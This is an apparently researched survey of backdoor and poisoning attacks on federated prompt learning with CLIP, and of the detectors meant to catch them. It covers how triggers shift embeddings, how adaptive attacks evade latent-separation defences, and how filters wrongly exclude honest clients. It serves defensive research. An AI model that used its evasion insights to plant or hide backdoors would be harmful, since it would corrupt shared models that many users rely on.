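Only the part of the movement that points from $t_y$ towards $t_a$ counts. In 512 dimensions, a movement in a random direction typically has about 1/23 of its length along any given direction. A random movement would have to be about 1.8 long to overturn the lead in this example, which is close to 2, the maximum distance between two vectors of length 1. Random noise is therefore very unlikely to work, so the attacker has to design the trigger to move the embedding in the direction from $t_y$ to $t_a$.

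The server does not know the attacker's target class, but it may not need to. Khan and colleagues made the first class of each dataset the target, so the direction of attack changed between datasets. SABRE-FL's detector was trained on one dataset but still classified most embeddings from the others correctly. It probably relies less on drift towards a particular class than on a general effect of noise on CLIP's embeddings. If so, these results are little evidence that it would detect triggers that do not resemble noise.

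### What the bound leaves open

Poisoned prompts can reduce the lead that the trigger has to overturn. If they cut it from 0.05 to 0.01 and leave the text embeddings as far apart as before, the minimum movement falls from 0.079 to 0.016, which is less than one degree. The model would still classify the clean picture correctly. The smaller lead would show in the text embeddings, which the server can compute from the submitted prompt, but not in the client's image embeddings.

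The bound also limits only how far an embedding moves from its starting point, which the server never sees. A trigger could move the embedding of a cat picture in among those of clean dog pictures, where it would look ordinary to a detector that received only the final embedding. However, if the trigger changes the predicted class even under honest prompts, the attack works without any poisoning, and excluding clients cannot stop it. Poisoning helps the attacker when the trigger moves the embedding only part of the way and poisoned prompts are needed to change the prediction. Such embeddings may still look like those of slightly unusual pictures of their true class.

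The attack success rates that Khan and colleagues report combine these two effects. Testing the same triggers on a prompt trained only by honest clients would show how much of the success comes from poisoning.

The first step of the argument fails outside prompt learning. FedEDAuth's clients, for example, train a network that works directly from pixels and can learn a trigger that the server's encoder does not pick up. Training an encoder to recognise what a picture shows does little to make it preserve the value of a few odd pixels, so experiments are needed to find out whether a trigger shows in its embeddings.

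### Counting samples instead of averaging them

Averaging a client's embeddings would dilute the effect of a few poisoned pictures, much as the client's update does. A small example shows how much it helps the server to score each picture separately.

Suppose one coordinate of the embedding is normally distributed for clean pictures, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A client has 200 pictures and adds a trigger to 20 of them, which raises the coordinate by 3. The client's mean rises by only 0.3, but the number of its pictures above 2.33, the 99th percentile for clean pictures, rises from about 2 to about 17. About 15 of those 17 are triggered pictures.

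Real clients photograph different things, so the number of pictures above the threshold is a better sign of poisoning than the mean. If every honest client drew its pictures from the same distribution, honest means would vary with a standard deviation of only 0.07, and the malicious client's rise of 0.3 would stand out. If honest means vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, that rise is unremarkable, but the malicious client still has an unusually high 17 pictures above the threshold. An honest client whose pictures all lie 0.3 above the usual mean has about 4. With an offset of 0.6 it has about 8, and it needs an offset of almost 1 to reach 17.

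Counting has its own weakness, as other versions of the attack show.

| What the client does to its 200 pictures | Rise in the mean | Pictures above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Moves 20 of them by 3 | 0.3 | 17 |
| Moves 20 of them by 1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Moves 2 of them by 3 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Moves all of them by 0.3 | 0.3 | 4 |

The count barely changes when a trigger moves each picture only slightly or when a client poisons very few pictures. The mean gives the clearer signal when a client shifts all its pictures by a small amount, which is a reason to use both measures, as FedEDAuth does.

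### Looking for poison in the representations of a poisoned model

Researchers first looked for poison in a network's internal vectors in settings where one party holds the training set and can inspect it. Two methods from 2018, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, became the standard baselines. In both, the defender trains a network on the suspect data, collects the vectors for all examples with the same label and looks for a separate group among them. Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which these vectors vary most and removes the examples farthest from the mean along it. Activation Clustering splits the vectors into two clusters and checks whether one of them is poison.

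Both depend on latent separability, the assumption that a network trained on poisoned data represents poisoned and clean examples of the same class differently. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, give two reasons why this usually happens. The trigger has to override everything else in the picture, so the network learns an unusually strong signal for it. The network may also learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to how it recognises ordinary objects.

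They then tested whether an attacker could avoid the separation by changing only the training data. On CIFAR-10, with 150 poisoned images carrying the attacker's label, they compared six existing attacks with two adaptive ones designed to evade this kind of detector. The table gives the share of those poisoned images each defence removed. SCAn and SPECTRE are later methods of the same type.

| Defence | Six existing attacks | Two adaptive attacks |
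|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 54–98% | 10–13% |
| Activation Clustering | 0–100% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 0–7% |

SPECTRE removed almost all the poison from each of the six existing attacks and only 0.2% of the clean images. When a model was retrained on the cleaned data, the trigger worked in less than 8% of tests. Under the adaptive attacks, the trigger still worked in 69.0% and 94.8% of tests after cleaning. The older methods were unreliable even without an adaptive attacker, since Activation Clustering removed nothing in two of the six existing attacks.

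Some difference between poisoned and clean images remained under the adaptive attacks when Qi and colleagues used the true labels to fit the best straight boundary between them, and the attacks became easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images. But a defender does not have the true labels, and the result is strong evidence that separation is a property of particular attacks, not a necessary effect of poisoning. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) draws the same conclusion about these defences and adds that every method of detecting backdoored examples has to assume something about the data or the attack.

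It is less clear how far this applies to a frozen encoder. The attacks that Qi and colleagues tested work by influencing what the network learns from the poisoned data, and clients' data cannot influence an encoder that is no longer being trained. But a frozen encoder also has not learned to associate the trigger with a class, so it lacks the strong trigger signal that usually separates poisoned from clean embeddings. Any trace must come from how the trigger changes the image. An attacker can also obtain a public encoder such as CLIP and examine its embeddings before joining the federation.

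### Finding backdoored images with CLIP

Three recent studies show how visible such traces are in CLIP's embeddings, each under different conditions.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, trained CLIP models on about 2.3 million captioned web pictures, some of them poisoned, and then searched the models' embeddings for the poisoned pictures. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, poisoning 0.01% of the pictures was enough for a patch trigger to succeed every time.

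That rarity also makes the poison detectable. Huang and colleagues took random batches of 1,024 pictures, which at such low rates contain about one poisoned picture or none. A poisoned picture's nearest neighbours in the batch are therefore clean ones, and they lie far away. Huang and colleagues measure this isolation with a simplified version of the local outlier factor, which Zhang, Xue and colleagues apply to clients' models. With $d_k(q)$ for the distance from picture $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $N_k(q)$ for its $k$ nearest neighbours,

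$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

A refinement called DAO raises each ratio to the power of the data's local dimension, so a ratio of 1.1 becomes 2.6 where that dimension is ten.

Huang and colleagues report results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned picture scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. With ResNet-50, DAO scored between 97.1% and 99.96% on ten attacks. With ViT-B/16, the image encoder that SABRE-FL uses, it scored between 70.8% and 98.2%. The lowest result came from a clean-label attack that succeeded only 19% of the time with that encoder. The best detection method also varied with the trigger. For a trigger blended into the whole picture, DAO reached 84.5% with ViT-B/16, while the plain distance to the $k$-th neighbour reached 99.7%.

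These are good results, but the encoder was trained on the poisoned data, as in the 2018 methods. The results also depend on poison being rare. Huang and colleagues report that detection works with up to 10% of the pictures poisoned. If a quarter of the clients each poisoned half of their pictures, 12.5% of all pictures would be poisoned. Within a malicious client's data, triggered pictures would then have each other as neighbours, so a server that judged each client separately would have to look for a tight group instead of isolated points.

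The search also found a backdoor that nobody had planted. The web collection contained 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption. Huang and colleagues recovered a matching trigger from a public CLIP model, and adding it to test pictures produced the associated prediction 98.9% of the time. An encoder can therefore contain a backdoor without being attacked, and an unusual group of embeddings does not necessarily come from an attacker.

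A second study comes closer to the conditions of SABRE-FL. In *Proactive Adversarial Defense*, Stein, Mahyari and colleagues (2024) trained a short prompt for a clean CLIP model with frozen encoders to separate pictures with triggers from pictures without them. They trained it on five kinds of trigger and tested it on a sixth, with equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The prompt averaged 86% on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic signs. Three convolutional networks trained on the pixels of the same pictures averaged 57–64%.

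This comparison is the most direct support for the claim that poison can be easier to detect in embeddings than in pixels. The networks received the full pixel data but mostly learned to recognize the five triggers in their training examples. The detector used features from CLIP's earlier training, which also worked on new triggers. It still needed examples to train its prompt, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 50% and 54% with the fixed wording "a photo of" instead.

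The average hides large differences between triggers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94–96% for four of them, 75% for a small square patch and 59% for a trigger that changes individual pixels. On traffic signs, the pixel trigger again had the lowest accuracy, at 60%. Stein and colleagues suggest that such small changes hardly affect the overall features that a frozen encoder extracts. Pixel triggers are among the oldest backdoors, and a network trained on pixels can learn them easily.

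Pooling results across a client's pictures does not make a detector with 59% accuracy reliable. Suppose each client has 200 pictures, a malicious client poisons 20 of them, and the detector errs equally often on clean and triggered pictures. At 96% accuracy, it flags about 8 pictures from an honest client and 26 from the malicious one. At 59%, it flags about 82 and 86, a smaller difference than chance would typically produce between two honest clients.

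The third study is about adversarial examples, pictures altered to fool a model that is already trained. It involves no poisoning, but the alterations resemble the faint noise in SABRE-FL's triggers. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) altered pictures to fool classifiers other than CLIP, then examined the pictures with CLIP. Stronger noise moved CLIP's embeddings further in a consistent direction.

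A simple detector that measured how close an embedding was to the end of that path had an AUC of 93.9% for one basic attack and 82–89% for four others. Its AUC fell to 66–67% for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, two attacks that search for very small changes. This fits the explanation that SABRE-FL's detector responds to a general effect of noise, and it suggests that the effect weakens as attackers add less noise. A trigger against CLIP itself must still move the embedding far enough to change the prediction, but a trigger against a separately trained model doesn't have to move CLIP's embeddings by any minimum amount.

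Krakover and colleagues improved on the simple detector by comparing each picture with ten sentences such as "An image with noise". They used 200 clean pictures to decide how to combine the ten similarities into one score. The wording of the sentences matters, since one with nearly the same meaning as the others separated clean and altered pictures poorly.

### Which kinds of poisoning embeddings can reveal

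All these detectors look for changes in the image, so they cannot detect flipped labels. Checking each image against its label should expose them, but Lodge and colleagues did not test FedEDAuth's per-class scoring against label flipping.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, provide the best evidence that checking labels works, although they tested it on a single training set and not in a federation. They use CLIP as an independent classifier and score each picture $x$ by how improbable CLIP finds its label $y$:

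$$S(x,y)=-\log p_{\text{CLIP}}(y\mid x)$$

If CLIP gives a picture a 99.3% probability of being a dog and 0.7% of being a cat, the picture scores 0.007 when labelled "dog" and about 5 when labelled "cat".

Xu and colleagues tested 11 attacks on CIFAR-10. In two of them, the attacker changes only the labels of chosen pictures so that the model learns to respond to a trigger. Without a defence, these two attacks succeeded 99.2% and 100% of the time. After Xu and colleagues separated the suspect pictures and retrained the model, the rates were 0.5% and 0%. Over all 11 attacks, the average success rate fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, while the best of eight competing defences left it at 20.3%.

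These figures describe the repaired model, not the detector's accuracy. The method flags two groups of pictures as poisoned: the 10% whose labels fit worst and the 10% that the suspect model learns most easily. Only 5% of the pictures were poisoned in most tests, so at least half of the flagged pictures were clean. A defender cleaning one dataset can accept this. But a federated server that applied the same percentages to each client separately would flag a similar share of every client's pictures, so it would have to rank all clients' pictures together.

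Detecting clean-label backdoors requires the second part of the rule, because every label is correct and CLIP finds no mismatch between picture and label. The trigger makes the poisoned pictures easy to learn, so the model's error on them is unusually low after a few passes over the data. In federated prompt learning, a server that received embeddings with labels could compute both scores. It would need only CLIP with ordinary sentences to compute the mismatch, and the client's submitted prompt to compute the error.

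The mismatch score would also make it harder for an attacker who relabels triggered pictures to avoid detection. For the false label to look right, the trigger has to make the false class score higher than the true class under the server's own sentences. Poisoned prompts cannot alter those sentences, so the trigger has to move the embedding by at least the full margin bound. The mismatch stays visible if the trigger falls short of that bound, and a shift large enough to exceed it may itself be detected in the embedding.

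All of this depends on CLIP recognising the classes. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, CLIP classified only 13.4% of the digits correctly, and one attack still succeeded every time despite the defence. The aircraft photographs in SABRE-FL's tests could cause a similar problem. The model misclassified about two thirds of them even without an attack, so many correct labels would look wrong.

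Xu and colleagues tested two types of attack by an attacker who knew about the defence. Success rates after the defence were at most 2.4%, a much better result than latent-separation methods achieved against the attacks of Qi and colleagues. However, the attacker in these tests could only supply data, while a malicious client in a federation also controls the training.

The table summarises what the server could find for each kind of poisoning, assuming clients send the true embeddings and labels of their training data.

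| Poisoning | Image embeddings alone | Embeddings with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels, pictures unchanged | No trace | Mismatch, if the encoder distinguishes the classes |
| Trigger added and label changed | Trace if the trigger moves the embedding | Mismatch as well, unless the trigger hides it |
| Trigger added, label correct | Trace if the trigger moves the embedding | No mismatch, but possibly an unusually low error |
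| Natural feature as trigger, label changed | Ordinary pictures | Mismatch |
| Noise added to spoil training | Trace if the noise moves the embedding | Possible mismatch, if the noise obscures the subject |
| Update altered after honest training | No trace | No trace |

Better encoders and better scores cannot remove the limit in the last row, because the client's data are clean. Khan and colleagues did not test model poisoning and list it as future work. Attackers who train on triggered pictures and then enlarge the update leave a trace in the embeddings, but it comes only from the pictures and does not show how much they scaled the update.

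## Whether a detector trained on auxiliary data works on unseen clients

SABRE-FL's server trains its detector on public images, some of which it has poisoned itself, so it has labelled examples of an attack without using client data. The detector is ready before the first round, whereas GShield assumes that the first several rounds are free of attacks. SABRE-FL's detector also scores each client separately, so it can work when most clients are malicious, which causes Krum and FLARE to fail.

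A detector trained on auxiliary data has to work on clients the server has never seen. Their pictures may show unfamiliar subjects or come from unfamiliar cameras, and attackers may use a trigger unlike those the server simulated. A threshold that flags 1% of clean auxiliary pictures may flag 10% of an honest client's. Li and colleagues' tests of their autoencoder did not cover these problems, because the server's data came from the same datasets as the clients'.

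### A bound on the detector's error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a bound on the error of a classifier that learns from one kind of data and then runs on another. For a detector $h$, it is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

$S$ stands for the auxiliary embeddings and $T$ for the clients' embeddings. A detector $h$ has error rate $\varepsilon_S(h)$ on $S$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ on $T$. $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of detectors the server could have trained, which for SABRE-FL means every possible setting of its small network.

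The server can measure $\varepsilon_S(h)$ directly, and in SABRE-FL it should be close to zero.

The distance $d$ uses the detectors in $\mathcal{H}$ to measure how much the auxiliary embeddings differ from the clients' embeddings. Any two detectors disagree on some fraction of each set, and $d$ is twice the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs of detectors. If some pair disagrees on 5% of auxiliary embeddings and 45% of clients' embeddings, half the distance is at least 0.40. Estimating $d$ doesn't require knowing which embeddings are poisoned, so the server could do it once clients have sent their embeddings.

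The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error on the two sets that any single detector in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. It is small if one rule works for both sets, and grows if a feature that signals poison in the auxiliary data is harmless among clients. For example, image noise might indicate poison in the auxiliary data but come from low-quality cameras on some honest clients. A kind of trigger that is absent from the auxiliary data can also raise $\lambda$. The server can't measure $\lambda$ without knowing which of the clients' embeddings are poisoned.

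The bound is probably too loose to guarantee anything for SABRE-FL. A network with 66,000 parameters should be able to separate aircraft from everyday objects almost perfectly, so one set of weights could flag every aircraft and nothing else, while another could flag nothing. These two detectors would disagree on nearly all the clients' embeddings and hardly any auxiliary ones. Half the distance would then be close to 1, and the bound would allow any error rate. Yet SABRE-FL's detector classified over 90% of aircraft embeddings correctly. The bound is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting the error rate.

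It also concerns the average error over all clients' data. With 20 equally large clients, a detector that is wrong on 5% of all pictures may be wrong on every picture from one client.

### SABRE-FL on unfamiliar datasets

Khan and colleagues do not break the detector's accuracy down by dataset. The table shows the final models' attack success rates with SABRE-FL switched on, which are more detailed but also depend on how strong the attack was on each dataset. The detector was trained on everyday objects from Caltech-101, except in the third column, where it was trained on flowers.

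| Clients' pictures | Main test | Detector trained on flowers | 32 clients | Trigger noise doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 1.1% | – | 8.5% | – |
| Pets | 4.4% | 4.4% | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| Textures | 6.8% | 4.7% | 14.1% | 4.6% |
| Aircraft | 7.6% | 0.2% | 24.7% | 17.2% |
| Food | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 3.9% |

The detector trained on flowers worked about as well as the one trained on everyday objects, even though flowers are a much narrower subject. This supports the idea that the detector responds to the effect of noise on CLIP's embeddings and depends little on what a picture shows.

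With 32 clients, the attack success rate was higher than in the main test on all five datasets. It was highest on Aircraft, at 24.7%, compared with 89.9% without a defence.

These tests provide little evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because they all use the same method of making triggers, and doubling the noise changes only a trigger's strength. Stein and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar types of trigger provide better evidence, and accuracy in those tests varied widely from one trigger to another.

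The most serious failures came when Khan and colleagues split the data unevenly, a test they added in response to reviewers. A lower $\alpha$ means a more uneven split. Each cell gives the attack success rate first without a defence, then with SABRE-FL.

| Clients' pictures | α = 0.9 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 22.3 / 8.4 | 22.1 / 8.5 | 30.9 / 8.3 | 32.6 / 20.5 | 24.5 / 13.8 |
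| Pets | 5.8 / 4.6 | 10.8 / 4.9 | 17.9 / 4.7 | 12.2 / 10.0 | 12.8 / 7.3 |
| Textures | 9.3 / 7.1 | 11.3 / 9.6 | 25.3 / 7.6 | 9.6 / 11.0 | 12.6 / 11.1 |
| Aircraft | 86.7 / 0.1 | 85.0 / 33.0 | 85.7 / 4.4 | 86.7 / 83.9 | 81.3 / 89.6 |
| Food | 36.0 / 3.0 | 14.7 / 2.4 | 36.1 / 33.2 | 71.6 / 19.9 | 56.7 / 37.3 |

At $\alpha = 0.9$, SABRE-FL cuts the average attack success rate from 32.0% to 4.6%. At $\alpha = 0.1$, it cuts the average only from 37.6% to 31.8%, and on aircraft the attack succeeded more often with the filter than without it.

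Unfamiliar subjects can't be the whole explanation, because SABRE-FL also let through more of the attack at the two most uneven splits in the first row, which uses the same dataset as the detector's training. The ranking is a likelier cause, since it can exclude honest clients with many wrongly flagged pictures instead of attackers. This could happen if the detector makes more mistakes on some classes than on others and a client has only a few classes. A list of each run's excluded clients and their scores would show whether it did.

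### Waffle

A detector that ignored the subject of a picture would have less trouble with new subjects. *Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients* (Licciardi, Leo and Carbone, 2026) proposes one called Waffle, which looks for noise and blur in clients' data before federated training begins. Each client sends one short vector that describes its whole dataset. The paper calls this vector an embedding, but it is produced by a fixed mathematical transform rather than a trained network.

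The server trains the detector on simulated clients. It takes a public dataset, leaves about half the images clean and adds noise or blur of random strength to the rest. It then divides the images among the simulated clients, half of them honest and half malicious, and repeats this with new clients in each of 100 passes. The public images must have the same size and number of colour channels as the clients' images, but they can show different subjects.

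Both fictitious and real clients summarise their data in the same way. A client first runs principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions $v_i$ in which its pictures vary most and the amount of variance $e_i$ along each. It combines the top $r$ directions into one vector:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{e_i}{\sum_j e_j}\, v_i$$

If the three largest variances are 6, 3 and 1, the directions get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The paper does not discuss the signs of these directions. $v_i$ and $-v_i$ are equally valid results of PCA, but reversing one direction changes the sum, so all clients need software that chooses signs in the same way.

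The client next applies one of two transforms to $\hat{x}$. The Fourier transform splits it into frequencies. Blurring a picture weakens its high frequencies, while random noise adds to all of them. The wavelet scattering transform instead compares small regions with wavelets, short wave patterns of different sizes and orientations. For a wavelet $\psi$ and a smoothing filter $\phi$, it computes

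$$S_\psi(\hat{x}) = |\hat{x} \star \psi| \star \phi$$

where $\star$ denotes convolution, which slides one pattern across the other. The absolute value measures how strongly each region matches the wavelet, and the smoothing averages the result over about eight pixels. Small shifts or distortions of the picture therefore change the output only slightly. The wavelet version produces 16 numbers, which the client sends to the server once. A small neural network classifies the client as honest or malicious, and the server excludes the malicious ones from training.

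The wavelet transform also never increases the distance between two inputs. Licciardi and colleagues present this as protection against harmless variation, but it also limits how much a faint trigger can change the transform's output. Their simulated noise is strong, with a standard deviation between 0.5 and 2.0, while their example picture of a noisy image uses 0.2.

### Waffle's errors in numbers of clients

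Licciardi and colleagues tested Waffle on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 100 clients, 40 or 90 of them malicious. They report precision and recall, which give a rough count of the clients the detector misjudged. On CIFAR-100 with 40 attackers, the Fourier version had 89.7% recall, so it caught about 36 of them. Its precision was 40.5%, so it flagged about 89 clients in all, including about 53 of the 60 honest ones.

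| Dataset | Malicious clients | Fourier: attackers missed | Fourier: honest excluded | Wavelet: attackers missed | Wavelet: honest excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 40 | 12 | 19 | 17 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 2 | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40 | 4 | 53 | 10 | 2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90 | 26 | 4 | 46 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 29 | 0 |

The wavelet version almost never excludes an honest client, and on CIFAR-10 with 40 attackers it is nearly perfect. The Fourier version is unreliable. With 90 attackers, its precision on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is slightly below the 90% that flagging clients at random would give, and it excludes almost every honest client.

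The paper emphasises that the wavelet version reaches 100% precision with 90 attackers. On Fashion-MNIST, however, its recall was only 49.1%, which leaves 46 attackers and 10 honest clients, so 82% of the remaining clients are malicious. On CIFAR-10, where the detector did best, about 15 of the remaining 25 clients are still attackers.

The effect on the shared model was small. The table shows its accuracy with plain averaging, with error bars of two standard deviations.

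| Training | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attackers | 75.5 ± 1.7% | 50.3 ± 0.5% | 17.0 ± 1.3% |
| With attackers, no filter | 73.7 ± 1.3% | 48.7 ± 1.3% | 16.4 ± 0.1% |
| With attackers, wavelet filter | 74.9 ± 1.9% | 49.6 ± 0.3% | 16.5 ± 1.0% |
| With attackers, Fourier filter | 73.8 ± 1.1% | 47.1 ± 0.4% | 11.6 ± 0.2% |

The wavelet filter's gains of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1 points are all within the error bars. The attack lowered accuracy by less than two points, so there was little to recover. The clearest change is the Fourier filter's loss of nearly five points on CIFAR-100, which would be expected if it left only seven honest clients to train the model.

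The gain was larger in a test on text, in which 40 of 100 clients shuffled the word vectors in their data and added noise to them. The wavelet filter raised accuracy from 38.5% to 42.7%, compared with 44.8% without attackers. With perfect precision and an F1 score of 0.73, it caught about 23 of the 40 attackers.

Licciardi and colleagues also tried an attack the detector was not trained on, in which clients blacked out half of each picture in small random blocks. They describe detection as almost perfect but report only the shared model's accuracy, which rose from 48.7% to 49.8% on CIFAR-10 with filtering. The unfiltered accuracies are identical to those for noise and blur on all three datasets, including the error bars. Separate experiments with different attacks would be unlikely to produce identical results, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

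None of these experiments tests transfer to clients with unusual data. The honest clients had almost the same mix of classes, and Licciardi and colleagues do not name the public dataset they used to train the detector. They argue that more uneven data would add no insight because class imbalance does not affect Waffle. Their claim needs testing, since a client's main directions of variation depend on what its pictures show. A client with only close-ups of fabric could have a very different texture summary from one with only ships at sea. They also leave backdoors to future work, so Waffle's results are not yet evidence that auxiliary detectors work against the attack that SABRE-FL addresses.

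### How an honest client gets excluded

In the earlier example, each client has 200 pictures and the server flags those above the 99th percentile for clean pictures. The example also shows how easily an honest client can look malicious. The table gives shifts and spreads in units of the clean auxiliary pictures' standard deviation.

| Client | Pictures flagged |
|---|---|
| Honest, same distribution as the auxiliary data | 2 |
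| Honest, all pictures shifted by 0.5 | 7 |
| Honest, same mean but a standard deviation of 1.5 | 12 |
| Malicious, 10% of pictures poisoned, as in the earlier example | 17 |
| Honest, all pictures shifted by 1.0 | 18 |
| Honest, all pictures shifted by 1.5 | 41 |

A shift of one standard deviation, which a different camera or a narrow range of subjects might cause, is enough to make an honest client look worse than the malicious one. If the server excluded every client with more than eight flagged pictures, it would almost never exclude a client whose data matched the auxiliary set, but it would exclude a client with a shift of 0.5 standard deviations nearly a quarter of the time.

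Ranking the clients doesn't solve this, because the honest client with a shift of 1.0 would rank above the malicious one. The server could instead compare each picture with the client's own median, which would cancel any shift common to all the client's pictures. But it would also hide an attacker who poisons every picture in the same way, as the malicious clients in FedEDAuth's test did.

Most of these errors affect clients with unusual data. Detectors that look for noise and blur are likely to exclude people with old phones, clinics with worn scanners and anyone who takes pictures in poor light. Licciardi and colleagues chose noise and blur partly because faulty sensors cause them, and they acknowledge that natural noise makes it hard to decide what counts as malicious. An operator may be right to exclude a broken sensor, but this is harder to justify if the finished model must work on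 pictures from many similar sensors.

Overall figures can hide harm to a small group of clients. Suppose five of 100 honest clients are rural clinics with older scanners, and the detector excludes four of them and no other clients. The false positive rate is 4% overall but 80% for the rural clinics. If the model's accuracy on their scans then falls from 85% to 65%, and their scans make up 5% of the test set, overall accuracy drops by just one point. Khan and colleagues removed honest clients on purpose but reported only overall accuracy, which could not reveal a loss of this kind.

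Mathematical arguments for filtering can also leave out the harm of excluding honest clients. Licciardi and colleagues prove that removing malicious clients gives a better estimate of the honest average, but they assume that every honest client's update has the same expected value, and real clients differ. If nine honest clients have an expected value of 1.0 and a tenth has 2.0, the honest average is 1.1. Excluding the tenth lowers the estimate to 1.0, the same kind of bias that an attacker would introduce.

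### Setting thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can limit how often a server wrongly excludes honest clients, whatever the distribution of their scores. In its simplest form, the server collects suspicion scores from $n$ clients it knows to be honest and flags a new client only if its score is higher than all of them. If the new client is also honest and exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely, the chance of wrongly flagging it is at most

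$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The limit is 5% with 19 trusted clients and 1% with 99, and the server has to count clients rather than images. FedEDAuth's 99th percentile over reference images limits how many of an honest client's images the server flags, provided those images match the reference set. It does not limit how many honest clients the server excludes.

Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, in *SD-CSFL*, a defence presented at the computer-vision conference WACV 2026, combine conformal thresholds with synthetic data. Their server generates pictures of every class with the image generator Stable Diffusion, so it needs no real auxiliary data. It used about 14,500 for CIFAR-10 and 20,500 for a set of 525 bird species. Like FLARE, SD-CSFL runs each client's model on the server's pictures, but it looks at the uncertainty of the predictions. For a picture to which the model assigns class probabilities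 $p_1, \ldots, p_K$, this is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

A client's score is its model's average entropy over the synthetic pictures. The entropy is 0 when the model assigns all probability to one class and 2.30 when it assigns equal probability to ten classes. The server picks a false-positive budget $\delta$ and rejects clients in the lowest $\delta/2$ and the highest $\delta/2$ of the round's scores. The table below shows results on CIFAR-10 with 40% of clients malicious. Each cell lists the result for a moderately uneven split, then for a more uneven one.

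| Budget δ | Scores the server accepts | Honest clients rejected | Attackers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13th to 88th percentile | 8% / 11% | 75% / 56% |
| 0.60 | 30th to 70th percentile | 17% / 20% | 100% / 100% |
| 0.75 | 38th to 63rd percentile | 27% / 31% | 100% / 100% |

Alharbi and colleagues used a budget of 0.60 in all their main experiments. Catching every attacker while rejecting a fifth of honest clients would be a strong result on uneven data. Median-based thresholds did worse. At the more uneven split, the better of two such thresholds caught 67% of attackers and rejected 18% of honest clients.

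The reported rates don't fit the rule. Accepting scores between the 30th and 70th percentiles keeps 40% of the clients. Honest clients make up 60% of the federation, so the server has to reject at least a third of them, not the reported 17% or 20%. The rule also can't catch every attacker if they all score higher than the honest clients, as the paper expects of backdoored models. In a federation of 30 clients, 12 of them malicious, the server would reject the nine highest-scoring clients, all attackers, and the nine lowest-scoring clients, all honest. It would accept the other three attackers. The experiments may have used a different rule from the one in the paper.

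With a budget of 0.60, the conformal guarantee means only that the server will reject no more than 60% of honest clients. Even that limit can fail when attackers' scores help set the thresholds. If the 12 attackers in the example scored near the middle, the server would accept all 12 and reject all 18 honest clients. A valid guarantee would need scores from clients known to be honest, such as the vetted clients that EnCAgg relies on.

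Exchangeability is also hard to justify when clients differ. The guarantee holds only on average across honest clients, so a server that wrongly rejects 5% of them may reject the same clients in every round. SD-CSFL could make this worse, because its server doesn't send the new shared model to clients it just rejected. They keep training their old models, which may look more anomalous by the next round. In a variant of the method, the server sends them the new model with a little noise added, which helps wrongly rejected clients recover but makes performance less steady.

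Synthetic pictures may suit this kind of test better than they would suit SABRE-FL or FedEDAuth. Alharbi and colleagues generated pictures with exaggerated artistic effects, which they show cluster separately from real photographs in embedding space. They present this separation as evidence of privacy, but if a server judged clients by their distance from the embeddings of such pictures, every real photograph would look abnormal. Even in their own tests, calibration with real CIFAR-10 pictures gave slightly better accuracy than calibration with synthetic ones.

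### Learning to compare

A detector might transfer better if it learned to compare examples instead of learning one fixed boundary around poisoned updates. A Siamese network does this by running two inputs through the same network and measuring the distance between the outputs. Training reduces this distance for inputs of the same kind and increases it for inputs of different kinds. Given a few examples of a new kind, the network can then classify an input by finding which examples it most resembles.

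In *Sibai*, Götz, Krauß and Dmitrienko (2025) apply this idea to clients' contributions in federated learning. They report that it outperformed eight recent defences in F1 score, prevention of poisoning and consistency, including in tests with adaptive attackers and large differences between clients' datasets, the conditions under which auxiliary detectors most need testing.

In SABRE-FL, a similar design could let the server adapt to a new domain using a few trusted embeddings instead of training a new detector. The server would still need a source for those embeddings. If they came only from common types of client, an unusual honest client's embeddings might not resemble any of them.

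### Attackers missed over many rounds

A detector that misses a few attackers may appear to work in a short experiment but fail in a long one. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (2022) named this problem backdoor leakage. Most defences remove much of the poison in each round, so the model learns the backdoor more slowly than its main task, but the remaining poison accumulates over the rounds.

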